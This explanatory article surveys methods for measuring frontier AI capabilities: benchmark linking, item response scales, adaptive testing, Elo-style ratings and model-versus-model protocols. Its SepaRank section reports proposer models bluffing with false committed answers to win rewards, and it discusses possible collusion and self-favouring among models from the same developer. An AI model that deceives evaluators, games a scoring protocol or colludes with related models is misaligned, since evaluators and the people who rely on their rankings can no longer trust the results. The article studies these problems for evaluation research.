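METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a developer had decided to add safeguards once a model could do a week of programming, or 40 hours, this interval would not show whether the model had reached the threshold. The developer would have to either add the safeguards or release the model without them, not knowing whether they were necessary.

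Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation most dangerous when the benchmark was already a poor measure, because people may believe the benchmark has settled a question about a capability. They add that regulators often can't update official lists of benchmarks as fast as the benchmarks become outdated.

A test that every model fails still puts an upper limit on how well they can do that task. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. This is evidence that the models could not yet do this part of AI research well. But it doesn't show whether one model came closer than another, or set a limit on how well they can do other tasks.

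When benchmarks can't put a good upper limit on a model's abilities, evaluators rely more on judgement. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) concluded that it was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. The main evidence was a questionnaire filled in by Anthropic, an interview with an Anthropic researcher, and a single task. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain about this.

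Experiments on real work also have problems. METR used to measure how much AI speeds up developers by randomly assigning their tasks to be done with or without AI and comparing the times. In its February progress report, METR (2026) calls this method unreliable because some developers refused to take part or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the measured speed-up was probably too small. Many developers also now run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task a less meaningful measure.

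Evaluators can learn more from inside a company, but outsiders then have to trust them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal information about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check which one it best supports.

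## Putting benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale

When a benchmark becomes too easy for models, evaluators move to a harder one, and the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. A model that scores 40% on the new test may be more able than one that scored 90% on the old. Linking puts both tests on one scale by using questions or test-takers they share. In one standard design for human tests, described in *Educational Measurement* (2026), two groups take different tests but also answer a common set of anchor questions. The anchor questions show how much the groups differ in ability, and the rest of the difference in scores comes from the tests.

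AI benchmarks rarely share questions, but many models take several benchmarks, so the models can link the benchmarks. Models have one advantage over people here because a finished model doesn't get tired or learn from the first test before it takes the second.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They treat a whole benchmark much as the Rasch model treats a single question:

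score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

Each model has one ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty (the ability at which a model should score 50%) and a slope. The slope is steep if the benchmark's questions are about equally hard, because a small rise in ability then takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

Ho and colleagues used only benchmark scores as inputs. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 in a complete table, and left out models with results on fewer than four benchmarks. A program then adjusted every ability, difficulty and slope together until the predicted scores matched the real ones as closely as possible, with a small penalty on extreme values.

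This puts models that never took the same test on one scale. For example, suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 1 and the old one has a difficulty of 0. The formula then rearranges to ability − difficulty = ln(score / (1 − score)).

| | Score on old benchmark | Score on new benchmark | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | – | 0 |
| Model B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Model C | – | 73% | 4 |

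Model B's 88% on the old benchmark puts its ability at 2. It scores only 27% on the new one, so the new benchmark's difficulty must be 1 unit above B's ability, at 3. Model C scores 73% on the new benchmark, which puts its ability 1 unit above that difficulty, at 4. A and C have no benchmark in common, but on this scale C is 4 units above A and would be expected to score 98% on the old benchmark.

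Model B's scores alone don't determine the slope of the new benchmark. If the slope were 0.5, the same scores would put the new benchmark at 4 and model C at 6. Testing model A on the new benchmark too would help, because it should score about 5% if the slope is 1 and 12% if it is 0.5. GPT-5 mini is one real example of a shared model. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, it scored 78% on mock papers for an American mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder mathematics problems.

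The data don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units, so researchers have to choose them. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4's ability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI builds its public index from 41 benchmarks and instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

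Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This is partly an assumption, because the spacing between the strongest and weakest models depends on which curve is fitted to the scores. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well as the S-shaped curve.

The index summarises most results well. Ability on its scale explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which were not used to build it, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Tuning for well-known tests did not distort the index much. Models' estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers report than on other benchmarks, which is about a fifth of a year's progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the index's correlations with individual benchmarks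 range from 0.46 to 0.96, according to Epoch AI, so it is a poor guide to some of them.

### Why the top of the index is uncertain

If the best model scores 3% on a new benchmark, the formula puts the benchmark 3.5 units above the model if the slope is 1, but only 1.7 units if the slope is 2. Scores that are all near zero give little evidence about which slope is right. Ho and colleagues think they have somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because so few models do well on them.

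Faulty questions distort the scale too. The formula assumes that a perfect model would score 100%, but errors in MMLU's questions keep the best models at about 93%. With a slope of 1, that score implies an ability 2.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, however able the model is, so an old test can lower the estimate of a strong model's ability. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) suggests giving each benchmark its own maximum score.

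These weaknesses matter because companies use such scales in safety assessments. Anthropic built its own version from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, to check whether its progress was speeding up. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, so its score had a wide margin of error. Anthropic estimated that recent progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as earlier progress, depending on where it placed the break between the two periods.

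Ho and colleagues had run a similar test on simulated data with no acceleration, and it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time. Anthropic's result was therefore a good reason to look for other evidence but a poor measure of how much progress had sped up. The company did look for other evidence, by interviewing its researchers. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, it kept using the score to judge how far a new model had advanced.

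### When the linking models are lopsided

Model B could link the two benchmarks because both tested the same ability. Suppose instead that the old benchmark tests science, the new one tests programming, and a model can be better at one than the other. The new benchmark has a difficulty of 3, and a new model with a programming ability of 4 scores 73% on it. The table shows the new model's position on the shared scale when different models link the benchmarks.

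| Linking model | Science ability | Programming ability | Score on old test | Score on new test | Estimated difficulty of new test | Estimated ability of new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 2 | 2 | 88% | 27% | 3 | 4 |
| Better at programming | 1 | 3 | 73% | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| Better at science | 3 | 1 | 95% | 12% | 5 | 6 |

The new model gives the same answers in every row. Its estimated ability ranges from 2 to 6 only because the model that took both tests differs from row to row.

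With many linking models, these errors mostly cancel out if some models lean towards science and others towards programming, but not if all the models lean the same way, which could happen if developers shifted their focus to programming between generations. The errors also build up over a chain of links. Five links each off by 0.5 units in the same direction add up to an error of 2.5 units, while random errors of that size would typically add up to 1.1.

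Real models are lopsided in this way. The index underpredicted Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified and the scores of Google's Gemini models on GeoBench, which uses images. It is less clear how much this harms the scale as a whole. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, the estimated rate of progress usually stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. But random removal leaves the mix of subjects about the same, so it doesn't test the effect of changing that mix. Anthropic warns that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker, and that only a few models and tests connect its internal results to public ones.

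Sometimes no test results link current models to a scale. Eight older question-answering tests best define one of the abilities in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, but nobody had run them on models released after mid-2024. Current models' positions on that scale therefore come from the analysis's assumptions. Running the old tests on these models would help, although near-perfect scores would show their positions only roughly.

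Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so that two science tests no longer have to be linked through a programming test. It requires a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in a field, which excludes the least informative results. However, it scales each field to the same level as the general index. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is unusually good at mathematics compared with other models, but it is hard to tell from the indices whether all models have become better at mathematics than at everything else.

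### Rating what each question demands

Evaluators can avoid this kind of linking by rating the questions themselves instead of inferring difficulty from who solves them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) explains one such method, ADeLe, which rates questions on 18 scales.

Eleven of the scales cover cognitive demands, such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Every scale has a rubric that describes levels from 0 to "5 or above" and gives three sample questions per level. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with ratings that five people had agreed on.

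To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, the researchers use only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for that knowledge. They plot the model's success rate at each level of that demand and fit a curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of these questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would push its percentage below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

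The ability also stays the same when other models come out, whereas values on the Epoch index can shift slightly with every new batch of results. The ADeLe Team considers this dependence on other models one of the index's main faults.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a program for each of 15 models to predict which questions it would get right, using the 18 ratings and how hard the answer is to guess. They scored each program by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.50. The programs averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks. A language model trained on the text of the questions also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but 0.79 on unfamiliar ones. The ratings therefore capture something that carries over to new tasks, though on unfamiliar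 benchmarks the programs still put a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order.

In a summary for Microsoft, the ADeLe Team reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. The closest figure in the 2025 version is GPT-4o's score of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which fell to 0.85 on unfamiliar ones, and neither score is a percentage of correct predictions.

### Do the scales saturate?

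Zhou and colleagues say that their scales do not saturate, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* quotes the study's conclusion that the method addresses saturation. The scales have no upper limit, but the questions can still saturate because the rubrics put everything from level 5 upwards into one category, and some scales have very few questions there. After the researchers set aside questions that had a higher demand on another scale, level 5 had 1,390 questions for applied science, 51 for quantitative reasoning and 19 for attention.

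The best of the 15 models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, succeeded on a fair share of level 5 questions. If a model solves more than half of them, its ability, meaning the level at which its curve crosses 50%, has to be estimated by extending the curve past level 5. For example, if a model solves 80% of questions at level 4 and 70% at level 5, a curve through those two points crosses 50% at level 6.6. If it solved 75% at level 5 instead, the crossing would move to 8.8. With only 51 questions, that difference of five percentage points is smaller than the standard error.

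Zhou and colleagues steady their curves by assuming that every model fails completely at level 20, and they give this assumption half the weight in the fit. The assumption rules out absurd curves, but it isn't evidence of what a model can do at level 6 or 7. To get that evidence, they would need harder questions and rubrics that distinguish between the higher levels. The ADeLe Team has asked other researchers to help write newer versions.

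### Levels based on the world's population

Level 4 in knowledge and level 4 in attention may not be equally demanding. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose defining every level by the share of the world's people who would succeed:

level = −log(share).

On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a question that one person in ten would answer correctly is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand would answer correctly is at level 3.

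Romero and colleagues used language models to estimate what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly, because nobody has given these questions to a random sample of that population. The models based each estimate on the question, the success rate of a group that had already taken the test, and a description of that group. To check the method, the researchers had the models estimate a whole sample's success rate from that of a subgroup, such as its younger members.

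On ICAR, a set of reasoning tests, the estimates were wrong by three to four percentage points on average. Assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup gave an error of nearly seven points. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the estimates were wrong by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted rates correlated at about 0.83, so the language models' adjustments made the ranking of TIMSS questions worse. Estimating rates for the whole world is even harder, because most people are unlike those in any of the samples.

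The estimates suggest that the original ADeLe levels mean very different things on different scales. Each extra level made success about 17 times rarer for attention, but only about five times rarer for knowledge. At those rates, level 5 corresponds to one person in 1.4 million for attention and one in 3,450 for knowledge. For comprehension, higher levels hardly reduced the estimated share of people who would succeed.

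The method becomes unreliable as the share approaches zero. A question that 0.1% of people could answer belongs at level 3, but an estimate that is three percentage points too high puts it at level 1.5. Testing people directly requires very large samples. If 1,000 people try a question and all fail, up to about 0.3% of the population might be able to solve it, so we know only that its level is probably at least 2.5.

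Even with perfect data, the highest finite level would be about 9.9, which corresponds to one person in 8 billion. If nobody alive could solve a question, the share is zero and the level is infinite, whether the question is slightly too hard for the best experts or impossible. Guessing sets a much lower limit on multiple-choice tests. With four options, about a quarter of people would get any question right by guessing, so its level could hardly exceed 0.6.

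A question can also be rare without being hard. Few people can read Palmyrene script because few have studied it, but a model trained on the right books might read it easily. Romero and colleagues conclude that current AI systems compare better with people in knowledge than in other abilities. This may be partly because no person has time to study every field.

### Asking fewer questions

Once evaluators know how hard each question is, they can save money by giving a model only the questions near its level. *A Benchmark Is a Sensor* describes how designers of a fixed benchmark can measure a narrow range of ability precisely by using questions of equal difficulty, or a wider range less precisely by varying the difficulty. Under the Rasch model, 1,000 questions of difficulty 0 give a standard error of 0.06 for an AI model of ability 0 and 0.39 for one of ability 5. Spreading the difficulties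 evenly from −5 to 5 changes these standard errors to 0.10 and 0.14.

An adaptive test can cover the wide range without asking all 1,000 questions. The table shows how many questions from the evenly spread set it would need to reach a standard error of 0.2.

| Model's ability | Questions chosen at random | Questions closest to the model's level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 253 | 102 |
| 5 | 500 | 110 |
| 7 | more than 1,000 | more than 1,000 |

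Choosing questions well reduces the number needed by 60% for the first model and 78% for the second. These reductions are theoretical. A real adaptive test needs some extra questions to find the model's level, and it may give wrong results if the estimated difficulties are inaccurate. Using fewer questions would help most on long tasks, where each attempt is expensive.

Ho and colleagues list several studies that apply item response models to language models' answers, including work on adaptive testing. These methods need results for individual questions, which are unpublished for many benchmarks, so the Epoch index uses total scores instead. Oddly, this means splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

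Evaluators can also choose questions by their demands. *Scales++* (2025) has GPT-4o rate questions on the ADeLe scales and uses the ratings to pick a small set. GPT-4o can rate a question that no model has attempted. Zhou and colleagues removed questions whose demands duplicated those of others and got nearly the same ability profiles from the smaller set.

The ability estimate for the model of ability 7 has a standard error of 0.29 even after all 1,000 questions, because the hardest question is two units below the model's ability.

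### Questions that nobody has solved

Harder questions would extend the scale, but evaluators can estimate their difficulty only if somebody solves them. If a model of ability 5 fails a question in ten independent attempts, its difficulty is probably at least 6.1. A hundred failures raise that lower limit to 8.5. No number of failures provides an upper limit, because an impossible question would produce the same results. A program that penalizes extreme values, like the one behind the Epoch index, still estimates a difficulty for the question, but the upper limit comes only from the penalty.

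The first success sets a loose upper limit on the question's difficulty. If the same model solves the question once in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its difficulty runs from 5.2 to 11. A scale estimated from answers can give only a minimum difficulty for an unsolved question, but a rubric can assign it a level, and the makers of some tasks can set the difficulty directly.

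## Ranking models by having them test one another

Once models can answer the hardest questions that people can write and mark, evaluators could have the models test one another. Chess engines have been far stronger than any person for years, but their developers can still measure small improvements because an engine can always play another of similar strength.

### Ratings from wins and losses

Engine testers use a rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for human players. The world chess federation, FIDE, adopted it in 1970, according to Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts their average score:

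expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

A player rated 2,000 is expected to score 76% against one rated 1,800. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets how much one result counts. If K is 20, the player rated 2,000 gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 5 for a draw or 15 for a defeat.

The Elo formula is the Rasch curve with the opponent's rating in place of an item's difficulty, and 174 Elo points equal one Rasch unit. As with test items, opponents near a player's level provide the most information about the player's ability. Engines have a steady supply of such opponents, because every improved engine is a harder test for the others.

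CCRL's *Blitz Rating List* (2026) uses about 1.96 million games among 2,782 programs and puts the engine Stockfish 17.1 first, with a rating of 3,792. We can't compare that figure directly with a grandmaster's FIDE rating, because it comes from games between programs. Adding 500 points to every program's rating would leave all the predictions of game results unchanged.

### When most games are draws

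From a balanced starting position, the best engines now draw almost every game against engines of similar strength. *Interpretation of the Stockfish evaluation* gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 79 draws and 2 losses. One engine won nearly ten times as often as it lost but scored only 58.5%, which corresponds to a gap of 60 Elo points. Draws have much the same effect as a test ceiling. Holding a balanced position is too easy for both engines, so most games don't show which is better.

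Engine testers solved this by starting games from positions that already favour one side. Each pair of engines plays every position twice, with the colours reversed, so that neither benefits overall. The engine with the worse position must defend well to draw, and the other must play well to win. In *Anti Draw Openings*, Pohl reports 1,000-game matches between the engines Stockfish 15 and KomodoDragon 3.1. The table compares a balanced set of openings with an unbalanced one.

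| Openings | Stockfish wins | Draws | Stockfish losses | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 94 | 895 | 11 | 30 |
| Unbalanced | 391 | 485 | 124 | 96 |

The unbalanced openings made Stockfish's lead more certain as well as larger. This wasn't guaranteed, because a larger number of decisive games also brings more chance variation. If we treat the games as independent, the lead was 8.4 standard errors with the balanced openings and 12.7 with the unbalanced ones. Balanced openings would need more than twice as many games to give the same certainty.

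Openings can also be too unbalanced. An opening that decides the game by itself is as uninformative as one that always leads to a draw. In *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a user describes a match between two copies of Stockfish, one of which could search twice as many positions per move. The copy with the larger search still failed to win the pair of games on about a quarter of the openings.

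The size of a gap also depends on the scoring. In one set of 20,000 games published by NextChessMove, the stronger engine led by 106 points when each game counted separately and by 232 when each pair of games counted as one result. The gain of up to 46 points that the Stockfish project announced for version 18 over version 17 therefore applies only to the openings, time limits and scoring of its own tests.

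Chess has rules that determine who won, but most language model tasks don't. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, therefore relies on human judgment. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes how a person sends one prompt to two random models and picks the better answer without knowing which model wrote it. This works only while people can tell which answer is better. Two methods from 2026 are meant to reduce or eliminate the need for people to make that judgment.

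### Rewarding questions that divide the models

*Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) rejects the obvious design, in which one model sets a question and is rewarded if its opponent fails, because it is easy to exploit. A model could win without being more able by asking which number it has in mind, or by multiplying two large primes and asking its opponent to recover them.

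Their alternative, SepaRank, puts each question to several models at once and rewards disagreement among them. A round works as follows:

1. One model, the proposer, writes a question with two possible answers, 0 and 1, and commits to one of them.
2. Five other models, the solvers, each state a probability that the committed answer is 1.
3. The proposer earns four times the variance of those probabilities.
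4. Each solver receives a penalty equal to the square of the difference between its stated probability and the committed answer.
5. After every model has had a turn as proposer, the evaluators put both kinds of score on a common scale and average them for each model.

Suppose three solvers state 0.9 and two state 0.1. The variance is 0.154, so the proposer earns 0.61. If the committed answer is 1, the solvers who stated 0.9 each get a penalty of 0.01, and the other two each get 0.81. A solver can always limit its penalty to 0.25 by stating 0.5.

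Solvers do best by stating their real confidence. If the answer is 1 in 70% of similar cases, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1. On a question about a secret number, sensible solvers all state 0.5, so the variance is zero and the proposer scores nothing. The same happens with the two large primes if the question asks for something like a digit of one of them.

The protocol also picks the more successful models as solvers more often as the game goes on, to stop proposers from collecting easy rewards by writing questions that separate weak models from strong ones.

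### The first SepaRank rankings

Han and colleagues ran two versions with 11 models from five companies, playing ten games of 20 rounds of each. In one version, the question was a short Python program that returned 0 or 1, and in the other, an ordinary written question. To save money, they ran the models with little or no extended reasoning.

arxiviq, in *Measuring intelligence beyond human*, gives the total scores. With programs, GPT-5.5 came first at +12.9, followed by GPT-5.4 at +9.7 and Qwen3.7-Max at +3.3, while GPT-4o mini came last at −6.9. The gap between the top two was statistically significant (p = 0.008). With written questions they were practically tied (p = 0.76). The two rankings correlated at 0.93.

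SepaRank scores also correlated at 0.94 with the models' average on existing benchmarks, and at 0.90 with Humanity's Last Exam. The lowest correlation was 0.61, with GSM-Symbolic, a set of varied school arithmetic problems. With only 11 models, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.78 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.94, and 0.02 to 0.89 for the correlation of 0.61. The models ranged from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5, and almost any sensible test would put such a wide range of models in roughly the right order. The correlations are therefore good evidence that SepaRank measures something related to general ability, but weak evidence that it can order the very best models.

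### When bluffing pays

SepaRank needs no judge because it marks solvers against the proposer's commitment, even if the commitment is false, which gives proposers a reason to bluff. In the version with programs, Han and colleagues ran each program and found that 87% of the commitments matched the true output. The false commitments earned 2.4 times as much reward as the correct ones, probably because they split solvers that worked out the program's output from solvers that anticipated the bluff.

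The winner, GPT-5.5, committed to a false answer 41% of the time. It asked the same kind of question sometimes with a true commitment and sometimes with a false one, so solvers had to predict which it had chosen as well as the program's output. Claude Opus 4.8 had the third-best solver score but came fifth overall. About 92% of its programs contained comments, many of which explained the calculation, so the solvers mostly agreed and it earned little as a proposer.

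The combined score therefore mixes reasoning with bluffing and the ability to predict bluffs. These are abilities too, but someone choosing a model for scientific work would not want them in the ranking. For programs, evaluators could grade solvers against the true output instead. They can't do this for questions whose answers nobody can check, where SepaRank is most needed.

Proposers can also benefit from quirks in how models work. One question in the trials asked whether "strawberry" contains exactly three r's. Language models process text in chunks rather than letters, so such a question can separate models for reasons that have little to do with general ability. Copying makes this worse, because all the models can see earlier questions, and one lucky discovery can count many times. arxiviq reports that duplicates rose from 3% of written questions in the first five rounds to 20% in the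 last five.

Errors that all the models share hardly affect the ranking. If all five solvers confidently give the same wrong answer, the proposer earns nothing, so it has no incentive to look for such questions. The reward also doesn't depend on which solver is right. If one solver outputs 0.9 and the other four output 0.1, the proposer earns 0.41 whether the lone solver is right or wrong.

Collusion is harder to rule out. Suppose a proposer words a question so that one solver from the same developer can infer the committed answer, while four others can only state 0.5. If the answer is 1, the favoured solver states 1 and gets no penalty, the others each get a penalty of 0.25, and the proposer earns 0.16. This could happen without planning, because models with similar training may predict each other's habits. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 are both from OpenAI, so it would be worth recalculating the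 ranking without the questions that each model set for others from its own developer, and treating a large change as a warning sign.

### Answers that stand until someone refutes them

Critique-resilient benchmarking still involves people but gives them a smaller task. It relies on the fact that a mistake in a 50-page proof may be very hard to find but can be easy to confirm once someone else has pointed it out. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, count an answer as correct if no opponent can demonstrate a specific error in it. The version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, compares the method to a courtroom.

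A contest starts when one model writes a question and an answer to it. If an opponent can show that the question makes no sense or that the author's answer is wrong, the question is discarded. Otherwise the opponent answers it. The author must then either accept this answer or point to a particular fault, such as a counterexample or a step that doesn't follow. The two models can argue for up to five turns each, and the other models vote. A unanimous vote is final. If the vote is split, a person decides whether the alleged fault is real, without having to solve the problem or check the rest of the answer.

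The Rasch formula is used here to calculate the chance that an answer stands, given the answerer's strength and the question's difficulty. A question's difficulty is the average difficulty of its author's questions plus an adjustment for that particular question. The method estimates all these values from the results, so nobody has to judge in advance how hard a question is.

Marro and colleagues tested eight models on 44 areas of mathematics. The strongest were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, and the weakest was GPT-3.5. Each model had to write one question per area and answer the other models' questions. The four strongest produced a valid question in every area, while GPT-3.5 produced only eight in total, even with up to five attempts per area. The valid questions led to 1,897 contests, and the answer was upheld in 1,226 of them.

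When Marro and colleagues calculated the ratings from part of the data and applied them to the rest, the ratings predicted 92% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 65% for a method that used only the overall success rate. A single strength rating for each answerer therefore describes these models' mathematical performance well, at least when the models differ this much in strength.

The study provides good evidence that the method separates strong models from weak ones, but little evidence that it orders the four strongest correctly. The ratings had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three outside tests, all mathematics competitions. But the four strongest models all scored above 80% on each competition, and the other four all scored below 30%. A ranking that put the strong group first and ordered the models randomly within each group would still have an average rank correlation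 of 0.76 with those scores.

### Can a weak judge rank strong models?

As models improve, people will have to settle disputes between systems that are much better at mathematics than they are. To simulate this, Marro and colleagues replaced the human judges with each of the eight models in turn. Each model's judgments produced a ranking of answerers that had a rank correlation of at least 0.98 with the original ranking, and the two rankings were identical when GPT-3.5 was the judge.

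But people decided only 44 disputes about answers in 1,897 contests. Unanimous votes or the author's acceptance settled nearly all the other contests, so a new judge could hardly have changed the ranking. The individual verdicts are more informative, and Marro and colleagues report that even the weak models usually agreed with the human judges, who had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science.

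In one of their examples, an answerer confused two ways of measuring the size of a mathematical operator and conceded the point in the debate. GPT-3.5 still voted for the answerer, although its written explanation agreed with the critic. Requiring a unanimous vote guards against such errors by sending the dispute to a person when the judges disagree, but this safeguard is missing when a weak model is the only judge.

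Shared errors are a more serious problem. Of the 1,819 answers that models gave, 1,201 were counted as correct because the model that wrote the question accepted them, and the protocol did not require any further check. If both models made the same error, a wrong answer would count as correct. Evaluators could have every model critique every answer, which would take more compute, but models trained on much the same text may all miss the same mistake. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that future models may refute answers that current models cannot.

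Better models would not necessarily be fairer judges either. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models in which the more capable models were no less biased towards their own work. The protocol bars both contestants from voting but lets other models from the same developer vote, and three of the eight models came from OpenAI.

Requiring models to answer their own questions removes many bad ones, but a model could still multiply two large primes and ask for the factors, since it can prove that its answer is right. If every opponent fails, the formula treats the question as extremely hard, so the opponents' ratings barely fall, but the model's rating as a question-setter rises. Marro and colleagues warn against treating the question-setter rating as a measure of general ability.

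The method also works only where a critic can point to a definite error. It suits mathematics and programming well, but Marro and colleagues caution against using it for ethics, creative writing or policy analysis.

### When no single order exists

A rating system ranks every model on a single scale, which makes sense only if model A tends to beat model C whenever A beats B and B beats C. This can fail if abilities diverge. Suppose A is strong in algebra and weak in probability, B is strong in geometry and weak in algebra, and C is strong in probability and weak in geometry. If each model sets questions in its best subject, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

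If each of these wins happens 70% of the time, the Elo formula needs a gap of 147 points for each pair. Adding these gaps around the circle would put A 441 points above itself. The best fit gives all three the same rating, which wrongly predicts 50% for every match.

The ranking can then depend on which models take part. The table shows each model's average score when every model plays every other model, first with one copy of C and then with three. Copies of C score 50% against each other.

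| Model | One copy of C | Three copies of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 60% |
| C | 50% | 50% |

B is now first and A last, although none of the models has changed. A developer could exploit this by entering several versions of a model that its main rival does badly against. Rankings could also shift this way unintentionally, if most new models came to share the same strengths.

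Blass's *About rating list and unballanced opening* suggests giving each chess engine one rating for winning good positions and another for saving bad ones, since an engine might be better than a rival at the first and worse at the second. Giving language models several ratings, such as one per subject, would also make cycles easier to detect. A simpler check is whether the ratings predict matches that evaluators left out when calculating them. The ratings did so in Marro and colleagues' study, but it covered only mathematics and included models of very different strength. Cycles matter most among models that are about equally strong overall, because small differences between subjects can decide which model wins.

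### What a relative rating leaves out

If every model in a pool improved by the same amount, the gaps between them would not change, and neither would the ratings. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation (2023)* concludes that rankings make comparison over time almost impossible, which is partly why it uses absolute scores for image generators.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by keeping old models in the pool. A finished model doesn't improve, so it can serve as a fixed point, much as shared models link benchmarks of different difficulty. But it becomes less informative as the newest models pull ahead. At a gap of 1,000 points, its expected score is 0.3%, so even a thousand games would give it the equivalent of about three wins, too little evidence to measure the gap precisely. Evaluators would need a chain of models in between, and errors would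 build up along it as they do in a chain of linked benchmarks.

Even a rating that is comparable over time only describes how a model performs against others. *ZeroSumEval (2025)*, another method based on competition between models, argues that evaluation in practice is mostly about comparing models, so rankings matter more than raw scores. That is reasonable for a customer choosing between two models, but a developer deciding whether a model needs extra safeguards has to know whether it can, for example, break into a well-defended computer network. The model could rank first or fifth whether or not it can do this.

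To learn what a model with a given rating can do, evaluators have to connect ratings to tasks. If nearly all models rated above 1,600 can find a certain kind of software flaw and hardly any below 1,400 can, evaluators can reasonably expect a new model rated 1,650 to find it too. A model rated 2,500 could probably do much more, but evaluators would have to give it harder tasks to find out what.

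## Tasks that can be checked but not yet solved

Evaluators can set a task they could not do themselves if it is easier to create than to solve. For example, few people could continue the sequence yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5, but anyone can produce it from its rule, which is to spell the names of the months backwards, keep the first three letters and add the term's position. The next term is enu6. Finding the rule from the terms is an inverse problem, meaning one that requires working back from a result to whatever produced it. An examiner who starts from the rule doesn't have to solve that problem, and can mark an answer by comparing it with the next few terms.

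The sequence comes from C-test ONE, which Hernández-Orallo (2026) built in *Artificiality's First Exam* to let weak models set problems for stronger ones. Item response models can't properly estimate a question's difficulty until somebody solves it, so C-test ONE estimates it from the hidden rule instead.

### From a hidden rule to a fair question

A fast, cheap model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, writes each rule in plain English and runs it several times to generate the sequence. Removing the items whose runs produced different sequences left 107 of 151.

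Many sequences have more than one sensible continuation. After a, b, b, c, c, the next letter is c if the rule is to write the nth letter n times, but d if the rule is to write one a and then every other letter twice. To catch such cases, Gemini 3.6 Flash also writes rival rules that fit the terms shown but continue differently. The test shows more terms until every rival is clearly more complex than the intended rule, and rejects the item if that never happens.

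A rule's score is the improbability of its wording, in bits. A small reference model, Qwen3-14B, supplies the probability, and each halving of it adds one bit, so a phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits. The lowest-scoring wording of the full months rule scores 128.3 bits. A rival has to score more than 20.6 bits above that, because adding an exception to a rule adds 20.6 bits. The lowest-scoring rival, which lists the five terms and then repeats a constant, scores 159.5 bits. This is 31.2 bits higher, so five terms are enough to determine the continuation. In all, 71 items passed this filter.

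### Difficulty in bits

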